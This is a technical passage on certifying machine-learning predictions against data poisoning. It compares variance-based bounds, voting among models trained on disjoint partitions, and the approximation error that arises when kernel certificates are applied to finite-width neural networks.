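With σ² = 0.1 and twenty trusted points at x, four new points with surprises of at most 1 can move the prediction by no more than 0.22. Far from all trusted data, the limit is 3.2, which is too loose to be useful. The variance must be computed from clean data, so the limit works for judging new contributions to a trusted dataset but not for a dataset that may already contain poison.

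Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data gives a different guarantee. If each record is assigned to a part independently of the others, an added record can affect only one model's vote. If 80 of 100 models vote for one class and 20 for another, an attacker must change about 30 votes, which requires adding about 30 records. However, each model is trained on only a hundredth of the data, which may reduce accuracy too much on a dataset the size of the warfarin one.

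For neural networks, the certificates are exact only at infinite width. If the network's smallest layer has w units, its output differs from the kernel model's by at most a constant times ln w/√w, with high probability. The factor ln w/√w is 0.22 for a thousand units and 0.014 for a million, but the constant is unknown in practice. A certified prediction with a narrow margin could therefore still change in a real network. Deploying the kernel model itself avoids this problem.
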